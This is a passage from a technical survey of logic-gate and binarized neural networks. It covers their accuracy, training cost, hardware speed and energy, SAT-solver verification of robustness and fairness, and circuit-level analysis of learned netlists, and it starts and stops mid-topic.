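An untrained router gave nearly half of the improvement on CIFAR-10, so dividing the kernels into groups helps even when the choice between them is arbitrary. Adding layers to the routed network brought no further gain.

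The plateau may also depend on the training set-up. LogicTreeNet scored 80.17% with 512 first-layer kernels, about 12 points more than Park and colleagues' network without routing, which had 576. For the 512-kernel model, Petersen and colleagues applied fixed edge and curve detectors to the input and used an ordinary neural network as a teacher.

The CIFAR-100 figure from Park and colleagues also needs independent confirmation. Their 62.46% is surprisingly close to their CIFAR-10 score, although the task has ten times as many classes. It is about twice the 30.96% that Brändle and colleagues got from a convolutional LGN. The CIFAR-100 network had fixed feature detectors and twice as many thresholds per colour value as the CIFAR-10 one, which may explain part of the difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the same method scored 13.35%.

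### Carrying a number between layers

ResoLUT addresses the problem of depth by letting layers pass more than single bits to each other. A gate that copies its input preserves one bit but cannot adjust it slightly. An integer in a residual stream can change from 5 to 6 and keep most of the information from earlier layers.

The ablations measure how much accuracy a floating-point network loses on CIFAR-100 when it is converted to lookup tables. At 32 layers, a network with residual connections lost 3.2 points, and a network trained and converted without them lost 5.0. When Fojcik and colleagues trained the original with residual connections but left them out of the lookup-table version, the loss was 6.4 points at 20 layers and 15.8 at 32.

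The stream does not need high precision. In an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10, cutting it to three bits, or eight levels, caused no loss of accuracy after brief further training. The stream also helps networks without convolution. Adding it to an eight-layer LILogic Net, the network with learned wiring described earlier, raised accuracy on MNIST from 61.6% to 97.8%.

Deeper networks still lose more accuracy in conversion. On CIFAR-10, ResoLUT performed best at 20 layers, while on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it kept improving up to 56 layers.

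### Time and memory in training

The original method trains 16 weights for each gate. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take 64 bytes, 128 times as much as the four bits of the deployed gate. The graphics processor also has to simulate each gate with floating-point arithmetic. A flat network of about 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on one A6000 graphics card.

Petersen and colleagues made training convolutional networks faster and less memory-intensive by computing a whole tree and the merging step after it in one operation. The program stores only the merged output and recomputes the intermediate values when it needs gradients. This cut memory use by 90% and memory accesses by 68%. Each gate trained up to 200 times faster than in the earlier software, and one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took about 30 seconds for the 28.9-million-gate model. Deeper trees remain a problem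 because going from three levels to four required more than ten times the computing resources for this operation, without an obvious gain in accuracy per gate.

Rüttgers and colleagues train each gate's four truth-table entries instead of 16 weights. They report a model a quarter of the size, gradient computation up to 1.86 times faster, and convergence in 8.5 times fewer steps.

ResoLUT chooses the wiring without a search. It uses 512 training images to measure how strongly each input bit correlates with each part of the original layer's output, then picks connections at random with probability proportional to those correlations. It then trains only the lookup tables, for six to ten passes through the data per layer, or about 156 passes for a 20-layer network. This is in addition to the 600 passes needed to train the original ResNet, which itself learned from four larger networks. The lookup-table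 network's accuracy therefore depends on first training several floating-point networks.

### Sequences and language

The main result on sequences is the recurrent LGN for translation described earlier. Brändle and colleagues report that it performed about as well as a GRU, a standard recurrent network from before transformers. In image recognition, LL-ViT puts lookup tables into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Fojcik and colleagues note that the tables replace only the feed-forward blocks. Attention, which combines information from different positions, and the residual stream both stay numerical.

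There appears to be no general-purpose language model made of trained logic gates. Park and colleagues say that scaling logic-gate networks to the size of large language models remains a challenge, and that these networks are still less accurate than both convolutional networks and transformers.

Some language models have very small weights but are not Boolean networks in the same sense. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which Microsoft released in 2025, has about two billion weights, each −1, 0 or +1, and Microsoft reports results comparable to those of ordinary models of similar size. Multiplying by such a weight is trivial, but the activations are 8-bit integers, so each neuron still has to add many 8-bit numbers. By the adder formula given earlier, each addition takes at least 37 gates, compared with about five for each bit in a binarized neuron. Attention also multiplies activations by each other,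 and small weights don't remove those multiplications.

BiT (2022) binarized both the weights and the activations of BERT, an older model for understanding text. At best, it scored within about six points of the original on a standard set of language tasks.

Any of these models could in principle be converted to a netlist, but most of the netlist would be adders and multipliers that training does not change. A language model with ternary weights is therefore much closer to an ordinary neural network than to a logic-gate network.

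### Speed, energy and unequal comparisons

LGNs are very accurate for their number of gates, partly because ordinary arithmetic needs so many. A 32-bit addition or multiplication takes roughly 1,000 gates, so the 61 million gates in LogicTreeNet-G could perform about 30,000 multiply-and-add steps. That is enough for a single linear layer from the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to ten classes, which scores far below LogicTreeNet-G's 86%. But LGNs have so far gained much less accuracy from additional gates than ordinary networks do.

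Logic-gate networks are fast because an engineer can lay out the whole network on a chip, so an image passes through it without any weights being fetched from memory. But the network has to fit on the chip, while a processor can reuse a few multipliers for a network of any size.

On an FPGA, LogicTreeNet-B classified CIFAR-10 images with 80.17% accuracy in 24 nanoseconds each, compared with 45.6 microseconds for FINN, a BNN with 80.10% accuracy. LogicTreeNet-B was 1,900 times faster, but the two networks ran on different FPGAs and used them differently. On MNIST, where both networks ran on the same model of FPGA, LogicTreeNet-S took 4 nanoseconds and FINN took 641, a factor of 160, with accuracies of 98.46% and 98.40%. Petersen and colleagues did not build the two largest CIFAR-10 networks in hardware because of the labour involved, so the network that reached 86.29% accuracy has no measured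 speed.

An eight-layer ResoLUT with an eighth of the usual trees reached 90.04% accuracy at 189,000 images per second on one FPGA. It was about ten percentage points more accurate than LogicTreeNet-B but ran about 220 times slower. Fojcik and colleagues call it the fastest of the compared models with accuracy above 85%, but that group includes LogicTreeNet-G, which has no measured speed.

A custom chip could be more efficient, but the best-known attempt has only been simulated. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, mapped each trained gate to ready-made cells for a 130-nanometre manufacturing process and drew the complete layout. They used 18 layers of 4,000 gates because the usual six layers of 64,000 had too many wires to route in that process. The simulated circuit classifies 41.8 million MNIST digits a second with about 97% accuracy. It uses 83.88 milliwatts,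 or 2.0 nanojoules per image, assuming a switching activity of 0.7.

No one has manufactured this chip, and the paper gives inconsistent performance figures. The text gives a delay of 23.9 nanoseconds and an energy of 2.0 nanojoules, but the comparison table lists 15 nanoseconds and 0.352 nanojoules. The table also compares the simulated chip with FPGAs and with chips made on newer manufacturing processes. One of these chips, a commercial microcontroller running an ordinary convolutional network, uses 1.1 microjoules per image and reaches 99.6% accuracy. At 2.0 nanojoules, the LGN would use about 550 times less energy, but it would misclassify about six times as many digits.

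Fieldhouse and Tang also added the expected chip area to the training error. An XOR cell in their library takes twice the area of a NAND cell, so this penalty favours smaller gates. On MNIST, it cut the average area per gate by 35% and lowered accuracy from 98.04% to 97.66%. On CIFAR-10, it cut the area by 25% and lowered accuracy from 60.07% to 58.82%.

Some published energy figures reflect only the gate count. Park and colleagues compare their MNIST network with TTnet and two other designs, and report 6.88 picojoules for their network's 11,000 gate operations and 225 picojoules for TTnet's 360,000. The energy per operation is about 0.000625 picojoules for all four networks, so the comparison leaves out differences in wiring, memory and clock speed, any of which could change the result on a real chip.

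Comparisons between LGNs and BNNs can be equally hard to interpret. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) cites a reduction of up to 2,000 times in area-delay product (chip area multiplied by time per result) for the lookup-table networks of Bacellar and colleagues. This is a best case that doesn't apply at the accuracy levels only the largest networks reach.

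## What a solver can prove about a Boolean network

A test set shows how a network behaves on a few thousand inputs. Because a Boolean network can be written exactly as a Boolean formula, a SAT solver can prove or disprove claims about every input in a set, even one far too large to test exhaustively.

### Turning a question into a formula

This is the same method used to prove a property of the adder. The solver takes the network's formula and the negation of the claim, and any solution is a counterexample, an input on which the claim fails. Hardware engineers build the same test as a circuit called a miter, whose single output is 1 exactly when the claim fails. Cheng and colleagues build miters for BNNs.

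The most common claim is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input leave the network's answer unchanged. For an image x with correct label ℓ, Narodytska and colleagues ask the solver for a change τ that meets four conditions at once:

```
−ε ≤ τᵢ ≤ ε                          for every pixel i
xᵢ + τᵢ is a valid pixel value       for every pixel i
o is the network's output on x + τ
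o ≠ ℓ
```

The image, the label and the limit ε are constants, and the solver looks for τ. If no τ exists, the network is robust at x for changes of up to ε per pixel.

For example, the five-input neuron from earlier fires when at least three of the literals x₁, ¬x₂, x₃, x₄ and ¬x₅ are true, and on the input 10110 all five are. To prove that flipping up to two bits leaves the output at 1, one adds the constraints "at most two bits differ from 10110" and "the output is 0" to the neuron's formula. At least three literals stay true after two flips, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This single query covers all 16 inputs within two flips. If three flips are allowed, the solver can return the counterexample 01010, which has only two true literals.

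### Questions about pairs of inputs

A proof of local robustness applies only to the neighbourhood of one image. Global robustness means that any two similar inputs get the same answer. The formula for it contains two copies of the network, one that takes input x and one that takes input x′, and each copy has its own variables for every gate.

Without a further condition, no useful classifier passes. If a network answers differently on two inputs, one can turn the first into the second a bit at a time, and the answer must switch at some step. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, therefore follow earlier work on ordinary networks and demand agreement only when the network is confident about x. The solver searches for a pair that satisfies

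similar(x, x′) ∧ confidence(x) > κ ∧ f(x) ≠ f(x′),

where f is the predicted class. In an LGN, the confidence is the number of ones in the winning class's group divided by the number of ones in all groups. With 40 ones for the winner and 10 for the only other class, it is 0.8. The neuron behaves in the same way if the number of true literals stands in for confidence. An input with three true literals can lose its answer to one flip, but an input with four can't.

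A solver can check fairness with the same formula by changing the definition of similarity. The two inputs now describe people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender, and a satisfying pair is a case where that attribute alone changed the prediction. Narodytska and colleagues also encode two networks in one formula to check whether a compressed network still matches the original, which is the equivalence check described earlier for circuits.

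### The first results on binarized networks

Narodytska and colleagues tested only local robustness. Their network had 500 hidden neurons, which gave formulas of about 5 million clauses. It scored 95.7% on MNIST, 71% on rotated digits and 70% on digits with a photograph as background. For each dataset they took 200 correctly classified images and gave the solver 300 seconds per image. The table shows the results of the plain SAT method on the digits with backgrounds, with ε in grey levels.

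| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer in 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 87 | 93 |
| 5 | 3 | 101 | 96 |

For changes of five grey levels, which a person would hardly notice, the method proved only three images robust and gave no answer for almost half. On plain MNIST it gave an answer for 180 to 191 of the 200 images, depending on ε, in about 80 seconds each.

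The network can also be split after its first block. One solver proposes a change to the image and the resulting first-block outputs, and another checks whether those outputs could lead to a wrong label. If they can't, the method identifies the outputs responsible and forbids that combination, which removes many proposals at once. On rotated digits, with changes of one grey level, splitting cut the average time from 57 to 13.5 seconds and raised the number of images settled from 179 to 197.

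Cheng and colleagues asked questions that involve no reference image, such as whether any input makes a traffic-sign network score highly for both "stop" and "priority road". They allowed the solver 90 minutes per question on 16 threads. For an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, it found an input that gave two classes at least 60% of the maximum score in about 11 minutes, and proved in one minute that no input gives both 90%. For a traffic-sign network with three layers of 500 neurons, it found inputs for thresholds up to 40% within five minutes and proved 95% impossible in 31 minutes, or 41 minutes with shared counters. It found no answer for 60%. They suspect this question is especially hard because 60% is close to the threshold where the answer changes from yes to no.

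They conclude that their approach scales to thousands of neurons. But for the largest network, with three layers of 1,000 neurons, the solver found counterexamples to all four questions, each in under ten minutes. Only two of the 13 questions in their experiments ended in a proof. A counterexample may look nothing like a road sign, because the formula allows every pattern of pixels.

The proof at 95% probably needs much less than half an hour of search. A class's score is the number of its 500 inputs that match its weights. Where two classes have different weights, exactly one of them matches the input, so if they differ in d places, their scores add up to at most 1,000 − d. Two scores of 475 add up to 950, which is impossible when d is above 50. Two unrelated sets of binary weights differ in about 250 places, so the last layer alone would rule the case out. A solver that works on clauses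 does not represent these sums directly and has to derive them from the individual gates of the counters.

### Faster solving with native constraints

In 2020, Jia and Rinard observed that BNN verifiers had scaled even worse than verifiers for ordinary networks. They combined their solver, which handles each neuron as a single counting constraint, with training methods that make the networks easier to analyse. The table compares their larger convolutional BNNs with ordinary networks of the same layout, whose figures they took from an earlier paper. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The change per pixel is a fraction of the full brightness range.

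| Task and largest change | Test accuracy, BNN | Test accuracy, ordinary | Verified, BNN | Verified, ordinary | Mean time, BNN | Mean time, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% | 98.95% | 91.68% | 95.6% | 0.11 s | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.54% | 77.59% | 59.6% | 0.12 s | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% | 61.41% | 30.49% | 41.4% | 0.18 s | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% | 42.81% | 22.55% | 19.8% | 0.18 s | 422 s |

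No BNN query reached the 120-second limit, but 24.1% of the ordinary network's queries did on MNIST at 0.3. These timeouts lower its verified accuracy because an unanswered query counts as a failure. Jia and Rinard describe the two networks' verified accuracy as comparable in most cases. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the BNN's is 11 points lower. The BNNs also classify far fewer clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

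*A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) uses integer programming to verify BNNs for digit classification and aircraft collision avoidance. Lazarus and Kochenderfer also compared their method's running times with those of verifiers for ordinary networks, and suggested that the time saved might justify the extra difficulty of training a BNN.

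Discrete values also let the solver analyse the same function that the device runs, because a BNN's counts involve no rounding. Verifiers for ordinary networks usually treat the arithmetic as exact, although the deployed program rounds floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard point to earlier work that used this difference to construct adversarial inputs for networks that a verifier had reported as robust.

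In their MNIST results for perturbations of up to 0.3, the smaller BNN resisted a standard gradient-based attack on 80.70% of the test images, but the solver proved only 66.42% robust. Every solver query finished, so the attack missed a real counterexample on about 14% of the images.

### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can contain mistakes. According to Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong results. Their own solver therefore records each step of its proof, and a separate checker confirms the steps. The checker has been proved correct down to its machine code. While building this pipeline, they found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing had not revealed. When the solver rewrote a constraint whose output was false, it did not update which input values it was watching for.

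Yang and colleagues used 960 robustness queries on BNNs of various sizes. Of these, 125 had no counterexample and so needed a proof. Within 500 seconds per query, their solver answered all 125, and the checker confirmed 124. An ordinary SAT solver working on clauses answered 77, all of them confirmed. A solver for whole-number inequalities answered 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 in time. When run without writing proofs, both their solver and Jia and Rinard's answered all 960 queries. The slowest query took 75 seconds with their solver and 309 seconds with Jia and Rinard's. Yang and colleagues still describe the BNNs that earlier solver-based methods can handle as toy-sized, with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

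### Counting the exceptions

The other 835 queries had counterexamples. Yang and colleagues expect trained networks to have them and argue that a yes-or-no answer is often uninformative. The number of counterexamples is more useful, because it distinguishes a network that fails on one nearby input in a billion from one that fails on half of them.

One way to count the inputs that make a network output 1 is to compile it into a decision diagram, a graph that reads the inputs in order and merges partial inputs that leave the same function of the remaining ones. For a single neuron, only the numbers of matches and misses so far matter. The five-input neuron's output is settled after three matches or three misses, so its diagram has 3 × 3 = 9 decision nodes. Each node's label is the number of ways to set the remaining inputs so that the output is 1. Working backwards, this is the sum of its two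 successors' labels. The first node's label is 16, so the neuron fires on 16 of its 32 inputs. The 784-input neuron with threshold 392 needs 392 × 393 = 154,056 nodes, and one addition per node counts its firing inputs among all 2⁷⁸⁴.

Whole networks are much harder to compile. The neurons in a layer read the same inputs, so a node in the decision diagram may have to keep a separate count for every neuron, and the number of possible combinations of counts grows with each neuron. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* uses a more general form, the Sentential Decision Diagram, which can branch on groups of variables. Its algorithm compiles neurons with hundreds of inputs if the weights have fixed precision, and the paper uses the approach to explain small convolutional digit classifiers and measure their robustness. The paper acknowledges that SAT solving is inherently more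 scalable. A compiled network makes it easy to count satisfying inputs, which is at least as hard as finding one.

Approximate counting avoids the compilation. The program adds random XOR constraints, each of which about half of the remaining solutions satisfy, until few enough solutions remain to list. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ. For the five-input neuron, requiring x₁ XOR x₂ = 1 leaves 8 of the 16 solutions, and also requiring x₃ XOR x₄ = 0 leaves 4, so the estimate is 4 × 2² = 16. Random constraints rarely split the solutions this evenly. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the estimate was guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 0.8.

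With 5,000 seconds per query, their counter finished 832 of the 960 queries, and the checker confirmed 827. The best earlier certified method, which works on clauses, finished 663, but the checker confirmed only 41. Its certificates have to list the value of every variable in each solution, and most of these are helper variables that encode the neurons' counting.

### Logic gate networks on tables of people

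Kresse and colleagues applied the two-copy formula to LGNs trained on five tabular datasets: German Credit, which covers 1,000 people and 16 features; Adult, which is used to predict income; a version of Adult with five income brackets; Law School; and COMPAS, which contains criminal justice records. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, for a total of at most 900. For each network, they searched for the lowest confidence threshold κ at which the solver could find no unfair pair, with a limit of eight hours.

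For gender and ethnicity, every search finished except those for the larger German Credit models. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, no search finished for a German Credit model with more than 100 gates per layer. With gender, the search finished for one model with 150 gates per layer. So a circuit of 450 gates can be too hard for the solver, although a COMPAS model with 900 gates took under ten seconds for each query that Kresse and colleagues timed. They suspect that larger input encodings slow the solver and that having more classes speeds it up, but they say the causes need further study.

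Some of the proofs hold only because no input meets their condition. The global robustness claim covers inputs that reach a confidence threshold, and it lets each numerical feature move by a set number of thermometer steps. This happened on the Adult dataset with four or five steps, where no input reached the threshold that the search returned. For fairness, at least one input was confirmed to reach each threshold.

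In another test on Adult, they fixed the first two layers at 150 gates and widened the output layer, then did the reverse. Widening the output layer increased solving time substantially, while widening the earlier layers increased it only a little. They connect this to the confidence score, which can take more values when there are more output gates. With 150 gates per class, for example, the highest confidence below 1 is 150/151.

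The circuit's structure suggests a further reason. In a three-layer LGN each output gate depends on at most eight input bits, however wide the earlier layers are, so checking 256 cases settles any question about one output gate. But confidence depends on all the output gates. The formula computes it by sorting the outputs so that the 1s come first, separately for each class and copy and again for all classes together. A standard sorting circuit for 128 bits has 1,471 comparators, each made of an AND and an OR gate. Its 2,942 gates are more than three times the 900 trained gates in the largest network. The formula for an LGN is therefore mostly counting, as it is for a BNN.

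Kresse and colleagues cite only one earlier verification of related networks, the work on Truth Table Net (TTnet), which covered only local robustness. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* describes TTnet's first and last layers as the parts a designer can adapt, for instance to suit formal verification.

### From "made of gates" to "easy to verify"

Despite these results, a network isn't necessarily easy to verify just because it consists of gates. Any logical formula made of three-literal clauses joined by AND can be built as such a network. Each clause takes two gates, since a two-input gate can invert either input, and joining m clauses takes m − 1 ANDs. The circuit therefore has 3m − 1 gates, all from the same 16 types that an LGN uses. Deciding whether this circuit can ever output 1 is the satisfiability problem (SAT). A method that verified every small-gate network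 quickly would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, and no one knows such a method.

Cheng and colleagues prove that verification is also NP-complete for BNNs with a single layer. They turn each clause into a neuron that outputs −1 when the clause is true. For (x₃ ∨ ¬x₅ ∨ x₆), with one extra input fixed at +1, the neuron computes −x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − 2. This sum is +1 if all three literals are false and at most −1 otherwise. An input that makes every neuron output −1 therefore satisfies the whole formula. The result holds even though the neurons are binary and have very few connections. Cheng and colleagues note that verification is no simpler in this sense than for ordinary networks with floating-point weights.

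Trained networks can be easy for a solver despite the worst-case hardness, but their gates alone can't explain why. Jia and Rinard's experiments come closest to isolating the cause, because all the networks they compare are binarized. The table shows four of their MNIST networks, tested on 40 images with a limit of one hour per image. Sparsity is the share of weights equal to zero, and a zero weight removes its connection. Each neuron is stored as "at most b of these literals are true", where b is the threshold.

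| Network | Training | Sparsity | Mean threshold | Test accuracy | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Zeros mostly in one layer | 81% | not given | 97.59% | 756 s |
| Small | Zeros spread across layers | 84% | not given | 97.35% | 0.002 s |
| Large | No penalty on thresholds | 82% | 148.3 | 98.88% | 2,443 s |
| Large | Penalty on high thresholds | 87% | 2.7 | 96.26% | 0.005 s |

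The two small networks have nearly the same overall sparsity and accuracy, but only 16% of the first layer's weights are zero in the slow one, against 91% in the fast one. Because that layer is convolutional, a dense filter reappears many times in the formula. In the large networks, the threshold determines how early the solver can settle a neuron's output. With a threshold of 2, three true literals are enough, while with a threshold of 148 the solver may need to fix 149. The penalty brings a neuron close to a plain OR or NOR gate, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the large network's accuracy fell from 53.91% to 35.17%.

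Discreteness alone gives an exact formula without rounding errors, but equally discrete networks can differ in solving time by a factor of several hundred thousand. Sparse connections and low thresholds account for most of that difference. Jia and Rinard note that sparsity also makes ordinary networks easier to verify.

The remaining factor is size, which is hard to separate from the others for LGNs. The networks that Kresse and colleagues verified have at most 900 gates, whereas the smallest CIFAR-10 network of the original LGN method has 48,000. They leave complex image classification to future work. They also did not compare running times with ordinary networks on the same datasets, because they could not reproduce those of the closest earlier paper. Another study they cite used a direct encoding and verified only one ordinary network within three days, but its networks and method both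 differed from theirs. A fair test would be to train a sparse ordinary network of similar size and accuracy to an LGN, then check the same property in both.

### Proofs without an explanation

Suppose a solver proves that changing any or all pixels in a particular image of a 7 by one grey level each doesn't alter a network's answer. The proof covers an astronomically large set of images, but it doesn't show which strokes the network relies on or what it would answer for another 7. A network that returns "7" for every image would pass the same test, along with every test of global robustness and fairness.

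A person could follow every line of a solver's proof and still be unable to say what any neuron detects. In the format of Yang and colleagues, a proof is a list of clauses that ends in a contradiction. Each clause follows from earlier ones, and the checker only has to confirm each line. In a clause encoding, many of the proof's clauses concern only the cells of counters.

A solver can, however, check a person's proposed explanation. If an analyst thinks a group of gates fires when a digit has a closed loop, they can write that idea as a second circuit and ask the solver for an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. But almost all patterns of 784 bits look like noise, and an explanation that is right for every handwritten digit may fail on them. To exclude the noise, the analyst would need a formula for "looks like a digit", which would make the network largely unnecessary.

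## Circuit analysis applied to learned netlists

A solver can check an explanation of a network only after someone has proposed one. Hardware engineers have methods for finding explanations, but they developed these methods on chips that people designed. Researchers have tried a few of them on trained logic networks, and the clearest results come from circuits small enough to draw.

### Conway's Game of Life in 336 gates

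In a cellular automaton, every cell of a grid holds a few bits and updates them by the same rule, using its own bits and those of its neighbours. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues trained logic gates to compute this rule. Their first target was Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is alive (1) or dead (0) and has eight neighbours. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive.

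The rule takes nine bits as input, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, and Miotti and colleagues trained on all of them. The final circuit gives the correct output for every one, so no separate proof is needed. Of its 3,199 gates, all but 336 only pass on one of their inputs.

A person can build the same function from 26 gates, using the full adder (five gates) and half adder (two gates) described earlier. Each adder line lists the sum digit, then the carry. The neighbours are n1 to n8, and c is the cell.

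```
u1, v1   = full adder(n1, n2, n3)                5 gates
u2, v2   = full adder(n4, n5, n6)                5 gates
u3, v3   = full adder(u1, u2, n7)                5 gates
ones, v4 = half adder(u3, n8)                    2 gates
p, q     = full adder(v1, v2, v3)                5 gates
twos     = p XOR v4                              1 gate
next     = twos AND (NOT q) AND (ones OR c)      3 gates
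```

Each of the carries v1 to v4 is worth two, so two or three neighbours are alive when exactly one carry is 1. The signal `twos` is 1 when one or three carries are 1, and `NOT q` rules out three carries. The last condition requires either an odd neighbour count, which must be three, or a living cell.

The learned circuit has about 13 times as many gates as this one, and an even smaller design may exist. Training rewarded correct outputs but did not penalize extra gates. Some of the 336 gates may also have no path to the output. Miotti and colleagues do not report removing such gates in this experiment, though they did exclude gates that copy an input.

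The results include a diagram of the learned circuit but no account of what its gates do. An analyst with only the netlist could still recover the rule by listing all 512 outputs, noticing that swapping two neighbours never changes the result, and reducing the table to 18 cases, one for each combination of live-neighbour count (0 to 8) and cell state (alive or dead). This would explain the function but none of the 336 gates, and it works only because the circuit has so few inputs.

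### A checkerboard from five gates

The second target was a checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares. Each cell now held eight bits, the first of which was its colour. The cells started from random bits on a 16 × 16 grid and had 20 steps to form the pattern. Miotti and colleagues scored only the colours after the last step, so training had to find the intermediate steps without direct supervision.

The circuit that updates a cell's bits had 2,816 gates, plus the gates that read the neighbours. After training, 22 gates did something other than copy an input. Removing those with no path to the output left five.

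Miotti and colleagues present the five gates as a diagram. A hand-made rule with three gates, which is not their circuit, shows how so few can be enough. Each cell keeps two helper bits for its column (a and a2), two for its row (b and b2), and its colour:

```
a      = NOT (a2 of the left neighbour)
a2     = a of the left neighbour
b      = NOT (b2 of the neighbour below)
b2     = b of the neighbour below
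colour = a XOR b
```

Suppose cells beyond the edge always read as 0. In the first two columns, a is 1, because both invert a 0 from outside the grid. Each later column inverts the value of a from two columns before, which gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on across the grid. The bit b does the same from bottom to top, and the XOR of the two patterns is the checkerboard. The correct values advance by one cell per step, so a 16 × 16 grid settles after 17 steps. The lines for a2 and b2 only copy values, so the only logic is two inverters and one XOR.

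The learned circuit behaves much like this rule. Its pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favoured a direction. The circuit also worked on a grid four times as large with four times as many steps, recovered when disabled cells were switched back on, and still formed the pattern when only 60% of the cells updated at each step. The hand-made rule has these properties because a cell's final value depends only on the cells to its left and below it. The learned gates may well work the same way, but similar behaviour doesn't prove that they do.

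A person can trace every gate in a circuit this small. Five gates are enough because the pattern is very regular, whereas classifying digits has no such short rule.

### Tracing a digit back to its pixels

In *eXpLogic*, Wormald, Koblah and colleagues (2025) use circuit analysis to explain the decisions of LGNs. They trained five networks on MNIST digits in pure black and white, cropped to 20 × 20 pixels, and reduced the networks step by step while keeping accuracy above 90%. Each network ended up with two layers of 2,500 gates, and they averaged 91.2% accuracy. Each output gate depends on at most four of the 400 pixels, and 250 output gates vote for each digit.

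Their algorithm starts at an output and works backwards through its fan-in cone:

1. It visits the gates that feed the output, then the gates that feed those, until it reaches the pixels.
2. It carries a sign along each path and flips the sign wherever the path passes through an inversion. A plus at the end means that ink in the pixel supports the output, and a minus means that a blank pixel does.
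3. It abandons a path if a gate's signal probability, the share of inputs on which the gate outputs 1, does not pass a threshold.
4. It adds up the signs at each pixel.

The result is a saliency map, an image that shows how much each pixel matters. The algorithm averages the maps over many thresholds to describe a whole class instead of one decision.

The signal probability can come from running images through the circuit, or from the formulas LGNs use in training, which treat a gate's inputs as independent.

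The maps helped explain errors. In one case the network labelled an 8 as a 2, and the map showed that blank pixels in the centre supported the wrong label. In another it labelled a 2 as a 4 because of a horizontal line with blank areas near the top and bottom of the image. Many of the influential pixels were blank.

Wormald and colleagues compared their maps with others by measuring how far they had to change an image, in the direction given by each map, before the network's answer switched. A shorter distance suggests a better map. The baselines were a random direction and two gradient-based methods. One of these methods, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

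| Direction of change | Mean distance to a switch | Images that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.9 | 92.1% |
| Gradient | 12.8 | 69.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| eXpLogic, map of one image | 5.9 | 91.2% |
| eXpLogic, map of a class | 5.5 | 92.0% |

Both gradient methods did worse than random changes, so beating them is weak evidence. Compared with the random direction, which is a fairer baseline, the new maps shortened the distance by 25 to 30%. When Wormald and colleagues removed only the ink that a single-image map marked as important, the distance fell to 3.7, but only a quarter of the images switched.

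They also extracted ten subcircuits, one per digit, each containing only the gates in that digit's fan-in cone. The abstract gives average reductions of 87% in size and 8% in running time, while the results table gives 86% and 10%. The reduction in size reflects the wiring more than anything the network learned, because each digit has 250 output gates fed by at most 500 other gates. Its cone can therefore contain at most about 15% of the 5,010 gates, regardless of which functions the gates learned.

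Each subcircuit decides whether an image shows a particular digit, such as an 8, by comparing that digit's vote count with a fixed threshold. The full network was right about 98% of the time on these yes-or-no questions, and the subcircuits were right 94.8% of the time. (The text gives the average loss as 3.8 points, slightly more than the difference between these figures.) The subcircuit for 8 scored 90.4%, but always answering "no" would score about 90%, because only one digit in ten is an 8. Only about half the images it accepted were 8s. A digit's cone contains every gate that can affect its votes, so the loss probably comes from the fixed threshold, which replaces the full network's comparison with the other nine counts.

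A saliency map shows which pixels matter but not how the network combines them. Whether the saliency algorithm flips the sign depends only on the gate's type, which works for a AND (NOT b). For a XOR b, ink at a supports the output when b is blank and opposes it when b has ink, so no single sign is right. XOR gates can be common in an LGN's last layer. Adding up the signs loses more information, because a pixel that enters once with a plus and once with a minus gets a total of 0, the same as a pixel with no connection to the output.

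Because the network is so shallow, each output gate computes a function of at most four pixels, and a table with 16 rows describes it completely. One table is easy to read, but each digit has 250 output gates, and the decision depends on how all the gates' votes add up.

### Rules for tables of patients

The same kind of network is easier to follow when its inputs have names. Yue and Jha (2024) designed the networks in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* for tabular data, such as patient records. The first layer compares numbers with thresholds and produces bits such as "age above 60". Layers of two-input gates combine the bits, and the last layer counts votes for each class. Training alternates between adjusting the wiring with the gates fixed and adjusting the gates and thresholds with the wiring fixed.

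Two things keep the networks small. Some thresholds drift outside the range of the data during training, so their comparisons always give the same bit and are removed. A symbolic algebra program then simplifies the remaining formulas. In the finished network, every connection into a class is a rule, and the class with the most satisfied rules wins, though a rule can count more than once.

Yue and Jha compared eight methods on 20 tables by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Their logic networks had the best average rank, 2.3, followed by LGNs with fixed wiring at 3.9, random forests at 4.0 and ordinary neural networks at 4.2. Decision trees came last at 6.1. On a table for recognizing the 26 letters, however, their logic networks scored 69.1% and ordinary networks 94.7%.

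Yue and Jha's networks used between 39 and 422 operations on average, depending on the table, counting each comparison, gate or addition as one operation. A decision tree needed one to six because it follows a single path. The networks are more accurate than trees but take more work to read, since a person has to evaluate all the rules and add up the votes.

Yue and Jha draw three of their networks as evidence that people can read them. The liver disease network uses five of the ten available features and has a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. The heart failure network uses six of eleven and reaches 70.5%, and the cirrhosis network reaches 59.3% over three classes. Each scores two to six points above the method's average on the same dataset. Yue and Jha did not test whether anyone could use the drawings to predict what a network would do.

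### What distillation passes on

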